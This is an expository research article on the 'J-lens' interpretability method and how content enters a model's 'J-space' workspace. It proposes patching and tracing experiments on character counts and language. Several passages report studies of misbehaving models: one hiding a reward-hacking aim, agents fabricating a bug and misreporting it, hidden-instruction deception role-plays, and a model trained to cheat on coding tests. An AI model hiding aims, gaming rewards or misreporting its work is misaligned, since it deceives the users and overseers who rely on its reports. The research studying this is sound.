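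In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds that all the pain is gone. The researchers read the J-lens at "is" in that remark, before the user has asked for anything. In the post-trained model, the top words were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. In the base model, they were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

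The researchers found the same pattern in three small sets of prompts. In nine prompts, a user mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical; in ten, a user described a hazard without noticing it; and in seven, a user asked the model to think of an item but not reveal it yet. The base and post-trained models gave similar replies. In the post-trained model, words for its reaction, or the item it would later name, were usually at or near the top of the J-lens ranking while it was still reading the user's message. They tended not to reach the top in the base model until the assistant's turn.

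The gradient may explain this. In pretraining, each word of such a message has its own loss, so the residual stream there has to help predict the next word. The researchers note that a post-trained model no longer needs to predict the user's words. Those positions then lose their direct signal and receive only the signal from the assistant's reply. The J-lens comparison doesn't show whether the base model already recognised the danger in some other form, so post-training may have taught the model to assess the dose earlier or only to write its assessment in words.

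Post-training also brings in content with no obvious use. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes and started its answer with the one it disfavoured. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in its J-space, much more strongly than in the base model's. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the disfavoured option. When they instead started its answer with a factual error, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped, but "BUT" was weaker. This fits poorly with the idea that content enters where it lowered later loss, because the word was strongest where it had the least visible effect. Weight sharing doesn't obviously explain this either.

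Further training can make content enter the workspace almost regardless of the prompt. One experimental model had learned to write answers that suit the supposed biases of the systems that score them, and to hide that aim. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the top 25 J-lens words, even on neutral prompts such as a request for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. Training can explain why "bias" enters during a multiplication, since the task itself gives no reason to select it.

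### Training on a reflection that never happens

If training determines what enters the J-space, researchers should be able to put a concept there without changing the prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, and cut off each attempt at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", followed by a reflection of two to four paragraphs.

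Haiku itself wrote the reflections, with twenty principles in its context from Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values Claude should have. The researchers then removed the principles from the training examples and computed the loss only on the reflections, so the loss did not directly reward better behaviour in the task.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. The model had to write a progress summary, which a second model scored from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real. The second test used 100 role-plays in which the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the J-space while the model read these prompts.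 To see whether this activity affected the model's behavior, the researchers deleted the J-lens vectors for such words, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Test | Model | Score | Score with the ethics-related words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabrication | After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deception | Before training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deception | After training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

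On the fabrication test, the deletion reduced the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so most of the improvement depended on the words that training had brought into the J-space. On the deception test, the deletion made the untrained model worse too, and the difference fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. The researchers suggest that the remaining improvement, about three quarters of the original, came from workspace contents missing from their list of words or from changes the J-lens doesn't capture.

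This is the most direct evidence that training can change which features enter the workspace, because the test prompts were the same before and after. How training caused the change is less clear. The task tokens had no loss of their own, so the training signal must have come from the reflection. The gradient could have passed back through attention and taught the model to prepare for a possible reflection, which would be pre-caching. Or the model could have learned to write "honest" at the reflection's tokens, and the same weights could then have written it at earlier tokens too, which would be weight sharing. Repeating the training with the gradient blocked between the reflection and the task would rule out pre-caching and leave only weight sharing.

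The researchers read the J-lens on two tests of honesty, where ethics is relevant throughout, so the readings don't show whether the trained model also has "ethical" in its J-space while it converts units or writes a recipe. If it does, training has changed what the J-space contains by default. Otherwise, training has built or adjusted something that recognises when ethics is relevant.

### Why fixed weights still need a switch

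A simple calculation shows when training should favour writing a concept by default. Suppose that writing it lowers the loss by $b$ when the later text needs it and raises the loss by $c$ when it doesn't, for instance through interference with other features. If the later text needs it in a share $p$ of contexts, writing it everywhere pays when

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

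Take invented values of $b=3$ and $c=0.1$, which put the threshold at about 3%. If the name of a passage's language were useful in 20% of contexts, writing it everywhere would lower the average loss by 0.52. If the number of characters in a line were useful in 1% of contexts, writing it everywhere would raise the average loss by about 0.07, but writing it only when needed would lower the loss by 0.03. Training could therefore lead a model to write "Spanish" by default and "46" only when a request calls for it.

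A model that writes a count to its workspace only when needed must have a circuit that detects the need, because its weights are the same whether or not the user asks for the count. Training can explain why that circuit exists, but attention heads, a gated neuron or an inhibitory feature could each implement it, and if they work equally well, the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

Training also probably didn't build a separate circuit for every pair of content and request. Training text can't contain many requests to imagine that a JavaScript program is in Python, or to give the first letter of the number of characters in a line, yet Claude brings the relevant word into the J-space in both cases. It probably combines parts that it learned from more common tasks, such as a signal that a count is needed. That leaves a weaker version of the training account, in which many requests share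 a moderate number of switches and there is no single selector. This version is compatible with the earlier sections on heads and gates, because it concerns where those components came from.

### Does practice move a computation out of the workspace?

People who practise a skill often stop having to think about its steps. Claude may have learned line wrapping in a similar way, first passing the character count through the workspace and later developing a dedicated circuit. But the finished model contains no evidence of this, and the circuit could have formed outside the workspace from the start. Practice also doesn't always make a task automatic, since translation still depends on the J-space.

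A better test is to train a model to do without written reasoning steps. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models on worked solutions and removing the steps a few at a time. GPT-2 small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with high accuracy while writing only the answer. Gurnee and colleagues cite work of this kind as a precedent for their reflection training because it shows that text seen in training can shape a model's computation even when that text is later absent.

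A model trained to work without written steps has to do the computation in its layers, but it may still use the workspace. It may use it more at first, since Claude relied more on the J-space for mathematics problems when it couldn't write out its steps. With further practice, dedicated circuits might take over. Deng's study predates the J-lens, so it can't show whether they did. To find out, a researcher would have to read the J-lens at several stages of such training and use swaps to check whether the answer still depends on the intermediate results.

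Evidence from one existing set of checkpoints suggests the opposite. Anthropic researchers had trained a model to cheat on coding tests, first with synthetic documents that described ways to cheat and then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, before giving it safety training. Gurnee and colleagues gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts and read the J-lens at the first word of the reply, which they fixed as "I". Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were already common in the readings after training on the documents alone. They became more common after the model had practised cheating, and less common after safety training.

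So this amount of practice strengthened the related words in the J-space. This result doesn't refute automatisation, because far more practice might have the opposite effect. The researchers also took the readings on ordinary prompts, before the model had written any code, so the readings don't show whether the cheating itself still depends on those words.

### When the workspace appears in pretraining

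Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't know how early in pretraining the J-space emerges, or whether it appears gradually or suddenly. The results on pre-caching, in which a model prepares information for later tokens, are weak evidence on whether small models have a J-space at all. If the workspace depends on pre-caching, and GPT-2 does little of it, GPT-2 may have little or no workspace, which would fit the failed replication on that model.

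A model's workspace could form gradually during training even if the model's ability to report its intermediate steps improves suddenly. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network abruptly begins to generalise long after fitting its training examples. It derives one way that a quantity inside the network can grow smoothly while the output changes sharply. Workspace directions could strengthen in the same way, with little visible effect until they cross a threshold.

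J-lens readings from successive checkpoints would also need careful interpretation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that changing a task to make a feature's effects more coherent predictably changes the lens's response to that feature. A word that first appears in the readings halfway through pretraining may therefore name a concept that the model had represented for some time, but whose effects on the output had only just become coherent enough for the lens to detect.

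## Experiments that would tell the mechanisms apart

Attention heads, gated neurons, competition and training could each explain why "46" enters the J-space when the model needs the character count and stays out when it doesn't. J-lens readings can't distinguish between these mechanisms, because each would produce the same readings. Researchers have to change one component at a time and check whether "46" still enters. The tests below all use the same contrast, so the result of one can guide the next.

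### Two questions about the same passage

One experiment would have a model read the same passage, with lines of 46 characters, in two runs. In the asked run, the passage would follow the instruction "In words, what is the line length? Give only its first letter." In the unasked run, "main topic" would replace "line length" in the instruction. The model would need the count only in the asked run and, as in the earlier first-letter task, would never state it.

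The two instructions must contain the same number of tokens so that every passage token has the same position in both runs. Researchers can then copy an activation or an attention pattern directly from one run into the other.

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) ran the closest existing version of this design on open-weight models, mainly Qwen3.6-27B. The hidden content was the language of a passage, and the question came after the passage. In one experiment, four instructions were each 14 tokens long and ended in the same nine tokens.

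The prompts must also match in the words they contain. Every prompt in Mazaheri's experiment included a table that paired languages with symbols, even if the prompt didn't need it. When the table appeared only in prompts that needed it, the measured effect of the question grew by 26%, because only one of the two prompts being compared then contained the name of the correct language. In the counting contrast, neither instruction should contain a number. A third instruction could ask for the number of sentences, which would show whether any question about a quantity raises "46".

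### Checking that both runs contain the count

If the model computes the count only when it needs it, there is no selection to explain. Researchers can check this with a linear probe that predicts line length from the activation at each newline token, where the running count equals the length of the finished line. They should train a single probe on other passages with many different line lengths, use it for both runs, and remove its J-space component, as Anthropic's researchers did with their tense probe. Otherwise the probe might work in the asked run only because "46" is in the workspace there.

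Mazaheri's probe, which chose among 20 languages, was right 57.5% of the time when the task didn't require the language and 80.8% when the model had to name it. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right 9.0% of the time. The language was therefore available in both cases, but less so when the task didn't require it. A similar gap for the character count would mean that the question partly affects how well the model computes the count, before any selection happens.

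*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, points out that a probe shows that information is decodable but not that the model uses it. Researchers could test for use by shifting the activation along the probe's direction while the model continues the passage. If the line breaks move, the probe has found a count that the model relies on.

### Finding where the runs first differ

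The next step is to measure the loading of the number words at every layer and every newline, and find the first place where it is higher in the asked run. Anthropic reported its J-lens results at 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4% of the model's depth apart. This test needs measurements at every layer and also within each layer, between the attention heads and the MLP.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the change in a word's score across one layer splits exactly into contributions. If $v$ is the J-lens vector for "46", $x$ the residual stream before the layer and $\tilde{x}$ the stream after the heads have written to it, then

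$$v\cdot x^{\text{new}}-v\cdot x=\sum_h v\cdot \mathrm{head}_h+v\cdot \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

The largest term shows which component wrote the number, but not why. An MLP may write "46" only because an attention head two layers earlier passed information about the request to it.

On Claude, the search should cover the whole workspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared each MLP neuron's weights with sparse-autoencoder features. Input weights matched the most workspace-like features most often in the early workspace layers, while output weights matched them most often in the late layers. Many neurons may therefore write to the workspace in the late layers, although some of that writing probably prepares the next token.

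A search this wide also produces false positives. Testing 60 layers at 200 positions involves 12,000 comparisons, and about 600 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Researchers should find the layer on one set of passages and confirm it on another. Mazaheri chose a layer using 20 examples and a head using 25, then fixed both choices before running the larger experiments.

### Copying outputs from one run into the other

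In activation patching, researchers save a component's output from the asked run and put it in place of the same component's output in the unasked run. The later layers then compute as usual. If $L$ is the loading of "46", the restored share is

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{unasked}}}{L_{\text{asked}}-L_{\text{unasked}}}$$

If the loading were 0.02 in the unasked run, 0.12 in the asked run and 0.09 after the patch, then $R=(0.09-0.02)/(0.12-0.02)=0.7$. The patch would have restored 70% of the question's effect on the loading.

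Researchers should patch head outputs and MLP outputs separately, but the shares of the effect that the two patches restore need not add up to 1. Suppose heads bring the request to the newline in layer 20, and the MLP in layer 22 writes "46" in response. Copying the heads' outputs restores nearly the whole effect, because the request then triggers the MLP. Copying the MLP's output also restores nearly all of it, because that output already contains the number. To distinguish this case from one in which the heads fetch the number themselves, researchers can copy the head outputs from the asked run while holding the MLP outputs at their values from the unasked run.

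| Copied from the asked run | If heads fetch the number | If heads bring the request and an MLP writes the number |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | High share | High share |
| Head outputs, with MLP outputs held | High share | Low share |
| MLP outputs | Low share | High share |

These predictions apply only to patches up to the layer where the number first appears. Later MLPs may amplify "46" regardless of which component wrote it, so patching in their outputs from the asked run could restore the number in either case.

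Path patching, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, is more precise because it changes only what one component passes to a single receiver. For example, researchers could send a head's output from the asked run only to the MLP in layer 22 and see whether that MLP then writes the number.

Patching in the opposite direction, from the unasked run into the asked run, tests whether the model needs a component. If two heads can each write the number, copying either one's output into the unasked run restores much of the effect, but disabling either one in the asked run changes little. Mazaheri patched 52 components in both directions between runs that needed the passage's language and runs that only continued the passage. Only the attention output in layer 39 of 64 raised the language's J-lens rank in one direction and lowered it in the other. The search was exploratory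 and did not correct for the number of components tested.

In a larger experiment, Mazaheri copied outputs from runs on passages in other languages. Copying the attention output in layer 39 had about 85% of the effect of copying the whole residual stream, and no MLP output in the surrounding layers contributed positively. This is good evidence that heads moved information about the language to the question's tokens, but only heads could have done so, because the question came after the passage. In the counting contrast, the count is already at the newline when the selection takes place, so an MLP there could write it.

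The measured effect of a patch also depends on the layer where researchers read it. When Mazaheri wrote a different language into layer 33, no trace of it remained by about layer 46. About half of the effect survived when the patch was at layer 36, and nearly all of it when the patch was at layer 39. A reading at one fixed late layer therefore can't distinguish a patch that failed from one whose effect faded, and Mazaheri at first misjudged where the process starts because of this. Reading each patch's effect three to five layers above the patch avoids the problem.

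### Separating where heads read from what they copy

If the patches point to attention heads, the question may have changed the heads' attention weights, or it may have changed the content at the positions they read. Researchers can separate the two by combining the weights from one run with the values from the other. Hypothetical numbers for one head show the four combinations:

| Attention weight | Strength of the count where the head reads | Amount the head writes |
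|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unasked) | 1 (unasked) | 0.1 |
| 0.8 (asked) | 1 (unasked) | 0.8 |
| 0.1 (unasked) | 3 (asked) | 0.3 |
| 0.8 (asked) | 3 (asked) | 2.4 |

The new weights alone restore 30% of the difference and the new content alone restores 9%. The remaining 61% appears only when both change. A researcher who changed only the weights or only the content might conclude that the head hardly matters.

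Freezing the attention patterns in every layer could stop the request from reaching the passage. The count would then stay out of the workspace whether attention heads normally fetch it or an MLP gate normally lets it in. Researchers should freeze the patterns only in the layers where the count first appears, after the request has reached the passage.

The same method works on a gated MLP, whose output is a product of two factors. Researchers can take the gate factor, $\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)$, from the asked run and keep the other factor, $W_{\text{in}}x$, from the unasked run. If a gate like the one in the earlier example controls entry, the gate factor alone should bring "46" into the J-space. If only the other factor does, the neurons' content signal must have changed before it reached the gate. In models with gated attention, the gate on each head's output is a third factor to freeze.

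### Tracing the candidate circuit

Patching shows that a component matters, but not which features it responds to. An attribution graph can suggest those features. To build one, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders, so that each active feature becomes a node, and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. The graph is usually used to explain why the model gave a particular output token, but here researchers would trace backwards from the score of "46" at a newline.

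The calculation treats the attention patterns as fixed. The graph could therefore show that a line-length feature reached "46" through a certain head, but not why the head attended to that position. QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers this missing part. If the residual stream at the reading position is a sum of features $a_if_i$, and the stream at the position it reads from is a sum of features $b_jg_j$, the attention score before scaling is

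$$q\cdot k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,(W_Qf_i)\cdot(W_Kg_j)$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Suppose the score rises from 1.0 in the unasked run to 4.0 in the asked run, and the pair "the count is needed" and "about 46 characters" accounts for 2.6 of the 3.0 increase. That would mean the request makes the head attend to the count. If most of the increase came from a pair such as "the count is needed" and "newline", the head would be attending to the ends of lines, whatever their length. Researchers also have to compare these scores with those of other positions, because softmax depends on the differences.

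Looking at what the candidate component writes also helps. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* lists the highest- and lowest-scoring words for a direction. The same method could be applied to the change in a component's output between the two runs. Number words would be at the top of the list if the component writes the count, and words such as "length" would be there if it carries the request. If a component suppresses the count when nobody asks for it, number words should be at the bottom of the list for its output in the unasked run.

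Linear approximations can fail badly on gates. Attribution patching, a screening method, multiplies the change in a component's input or output by the slope of the final result with respect to that input or output, so it can estimate thousands of patches at once. In the earlier gate example, the gate input rises from −2 to 3 while the count signal stays at 4, and the amount written rises by about 12.4. But the slope of SiLU at −2 is about −0.09, so the linear estimate is $-0.09\times5\times4\approx-1.8$, which has the wrong sign. Researchers relying on this estimate could dismiss the neuron that controls entry, so they should patch the actual gate values before ruling a neuron out.

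### Inserting the request without the question

If a request signal selects the count, the signal should work without the words of the question. To extract it, researchers can subtract the passage-token activations in the unasked run from those in the asked run, at a layer before the number appears. They then average the differences over passages with many line lengths:

$$s=\operatorname{mean}\left(h_{\text{asked}}-h_{\text{unasked}}\right)$$

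The individual numbers should mostly cancel out in the average, and researchers can remove what remains by projecting out the J-lens vectors for number words.

They then add $s$ to the unasked run on a new passage whose lines are 61 characters long. If "61" enters the J-space, $s$ contains a request and the model has supplied the content. If the same number enters for every passage, $s$ still contains content. If nothing enters, the layer may be wrong or the request may not be a single direction, so this would be weak evidence against a shared signal.

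If the insertion is repeated with the attention patterns frozen, an MLP gate at the newline should still respond to the signal, but heads that have to change where they attend should not. Inserting $s$ at successively later layers should also show where it stops working, which locates the component that responds to it.

Researchers should also try the reverse, strengthening the count without a request and using only directions outside the J-space. If the count enters the workspace at two or three times its original strength, it was probably below a threshold or weaker than competing content. If a gate controls entry, the count should stay out at any ordinary strength.

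### Testing whether one selector serves many contents

The same procedure can test verb tense, British or American spelling, and the language of a passage. If one selector handles all of them, the components that restore "46" should also restore "past" and "British". If researchers pick the 20 most effective heads out of 1,000 for each property, two unrelated lists would share 0.4 heads on average, so ten shared heads would be a clear sign of a shared mechanism.

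Shared heads might still deliver every kind of request, even if separate neurons or heads write the answers. To test this, researchers can insert the request signal for tense into a passage and see whether only "past" enters the workspace, or "British" and the line length as well. They can also patch the components that write one property and check whether the others change.

Language is difficult to test on Claude because "Spanish" enters at about the same rate whatever the task. If the loading is 0.11 in the unasked run and 0.12 in the asked run, an error of 0.005 in the patched value changes the restored share by 0.5. Mazaheri refused to calculate ratios with such small denominators. But on Qwen3.6-27B, the language's name ranked higher when the task needed it, so the test may work there. On Claude, researchers could try to keep "Spanish" out by telling the model that the language is irrelevant,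 then look for the component that responds to that instruction.

### Adding unrelated concepts

If features compete for the workspace, "46" should weaken as more unrelated content enters. Researchers could test this by telling the model to keep one, two, four or eight other concepts in mind during the asked run, or by adding the J-lens vector of one unrelated concept at increasing strength.

Some loss of loading is expected, because loading depends on everything else in the activation. The loss would be evidence of competition if, a few layers later, it were larger than the loss caused by a random vector of the same length.

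If the added concepts weaken the count only when they are present before it enters the workspace, they prevent its entry. If they also weaken it when added afterwards, they displace it. A sudden drop at a certain strength would resemble the sharp transitions of ignition, while a steady decline would fit interference or normalisation better.

None of this shows that competition keeps the count out of the workspace when the model isn't asked for it. Researchers could test this by deleting the J-lens vectors of the topic words in a run without the question. If those words are crowding out the count, "46" should then appear.

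### Repeating the tests during training

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, can show when each part develops. The probe may find the count long before any question can bring it into the J-space. If training builds a separate route for each content, the count, the tense and the spelling should start entering the J-space at different checkpoints. If they all depend on one selector, they should start entering at about the same time, provided the model already computes all three.

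The researchers would have to build a new J-lens for every checkpoint, since the directions can change during training. They should also record how well the model answers the questions, since J-lens readings can lag behind what the model represents.

The open Pythia and OLMo models have many released checkpoints. Most are base models, which respond better to a few worked examples than to an instruction, and early checkpoints won't be able to do the task at all.

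Changing the training data would be a stronger test of cause. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on datasets in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the texts end with a question about line length. If the earlier calculation of trade-offs is right, the copies trained on more of these questions should start to write the count to the workspace even when the text doesn't ask for it.

### What each explanation predicts

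The training column covers the case where training has built a separate route for each content. Each route could still consist of heads or gates, so the predictions in this column are mainly about differences between contents.

| Test | Heads fetch the count | An MLP gate lets it through | Other contents crowd it out | Separate routes from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the count | Works in both runs | Works in both runs | Works in both runs | Works in both runs |
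| First rise in the asked run | After attention heads | After an MLP | In both runs at first, then fades in the unasked run | Varies with the content |
| Copy head outputs, hold MLPs | "46" enters | "46" stays out | Enters only if the patch removes the rivals | Varies with the content |
| Copy attention weights alone | Restores a large share | Restores little | Restores little unless the rivals weaken | Varies with the content |
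| Copy gate factors alone | Restores little | Restores a large share | Restores little unless the rivals weaken | Varies with the content |
| Trace features | The request changes the heads' queries | The request and the count meet in an MLP | Topic features suppress number words | A different circuit for each content |
| Insert the request alone | Works if attention can change | Works with attention frozen | Works only if it weakens the rivals | Works only where contents share a signal |
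| Try other contents | Different heads or combinations of heads | Shared signals, often different neurons | The same rivals exclude several contents | Little overlap |
| Add unrelated concepts | Little change | Little change | "46" weakens | Little change |
| Delete topic words, unasked run | Little change | Little change | "46" enters | Little change |
| Compare checkpoints | Entry begins when the heads develop | Entry begins when the gate develops | Exclusion becomes stronger with training | Contents begin to enter at different times |

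A mixed result is likely. Attention heads might bring the request, an MLP might write the count, and competition might then determine how long the count stays in the workspace. The first probe can't show which explanation is right, but without it a failure to compute the count could be mistaken for a failure to select it.

### How the tests could mislead

A patched model contains combinations of activations that would never occur in ordinary use. Mazaheri disabled the MLP in layer 39 in two ways and measured accuracy on a simple yes-or-no question. Setting the MLP's output to zero lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, but replacing it with an average from other prompts lowered accuracy by only 2. Most of the damage therefore came from the unnatural value of zero. Researchers should also check that the model can still do its original task after a patch. When accuracy fell below about half,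 Mazaheri did not treat the result as evidence that the patch had carried content.

A low restored share doesn't rule a component out, even when patches are combined. Copying the residual stream at layer 42 raised the rate of the predicted new answer by 0.43 over that of other wrong answers, but copying 14 attention and MLP outputs from layers 36 to 42 together raised it by only 0.03. The components may have little joint effect, or their copied outputs may not work together in the new run.

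Other components can also compensate for one that researchers disable. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name when the usual heads are missing. Suppose a head contributes 0.06 to a loading of 0.12, but disabling it lowers the loading only to 0.10. If disabling it while holding all later components at their normal outputs lowers the loading to 0.06, those components had been making up 0.04. Both measurements are useful because the drop of 0.06 shows what the head normally writes and the drop of 0.02 shows whether the model can do without it.

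The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Mazaheri first used a percentile rank over a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, where first place and 25th place differ by only 0.0001. Switching to a logarithmic scale, where they differ by 1.4, moved the peak of the effect by about 15 layers. Sparse decomposition wasn't a good substitute, because the coefficient for the correct language was exactly zero in about 91% of activations. Researchers should report loading, the word's unscaled score, and its logarithmic rank together, and trust a conclusion more if it holds for all three.

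The model may not use what the J-lens reads, even when the reading is accurate. In Mazaheri's study, patches to three components changed the J-lens reading by nearly the same amount, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. In the counting contrast, researchers can check whether a patch that removes "46" from the asked run also makes the answer "F" less likely. If it doesn't, the J-lens may have picked up a copy of the count that later layers don't use.

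Sample size is a simpler problem. Anthropic's character-count experiment used eleven passages. If a patch worked on eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 43% to 90%. Small design choices can also change the results. When Mazaheri paired the same prompts in four different random ways, between 15 and 23 of 42 components had significant effects, but only 14 had them in all four pairings. Most of the unstable results came from single heads. Pairing each passage with itself avoids that problem here, but the wording of the instructions could cause similar variation, so researchers should try several wordings.

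### What open tools and models allow

Much of this work doesn't require access to Claude. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues released code for building and using J-lenses, along with the prompts from their main experiments. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, hosts an interactive version for open models. A small model is enough to learn the method. *J-Space* applied the lens to Gemma-3-4b and found "spiders" at the top of the ranking in layers 22 to 24 of 34 for a sentence about an animal that spins webs.

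Finding one model that suits every test is harder. Qwen3.6-27B has a published J-lens and did well on the language task, but its tokenizer splits every number that follows a space into at least two tokens, so Mazaheri excluded tasks with numerical answers. Researchers would have to use number words, if those are single tokens, or make template-lens vectors for the numbers. The model also uses standard attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the other 48 have no ordinary attention pattern to freeze or trace.

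Llama-3.1-8B answered only 61% of the questions that required it to work out the language and look up its symbol, which was too low to distinguish a successful patch from a damaged model. Mazaheri rejected one Gemma-3 model because it failed a check on how its MLPs respond to rescaled inputs, and because its published lens lost small values in a 16-bit number format. Models that send each token to a few of many expert MLPs are also a poor choice, because changing the question might change which experts process the passage.

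Researchers could start by running the language contrast on Qwen3.6-27B, with the question before the passage instead of after it. The model's 16 standard attention layers have 24 heads each, so patching every head once on 100 passages would take 38,400 runs over short prompts. Researchers could then run the counting contrast on a model that has standard attention in every layer, single tokens for number words, and transcoders for the attribution graphs. Before building a lens for that model, they should check that it can both wrap lines and report their length, because the comparison requires both abilities.
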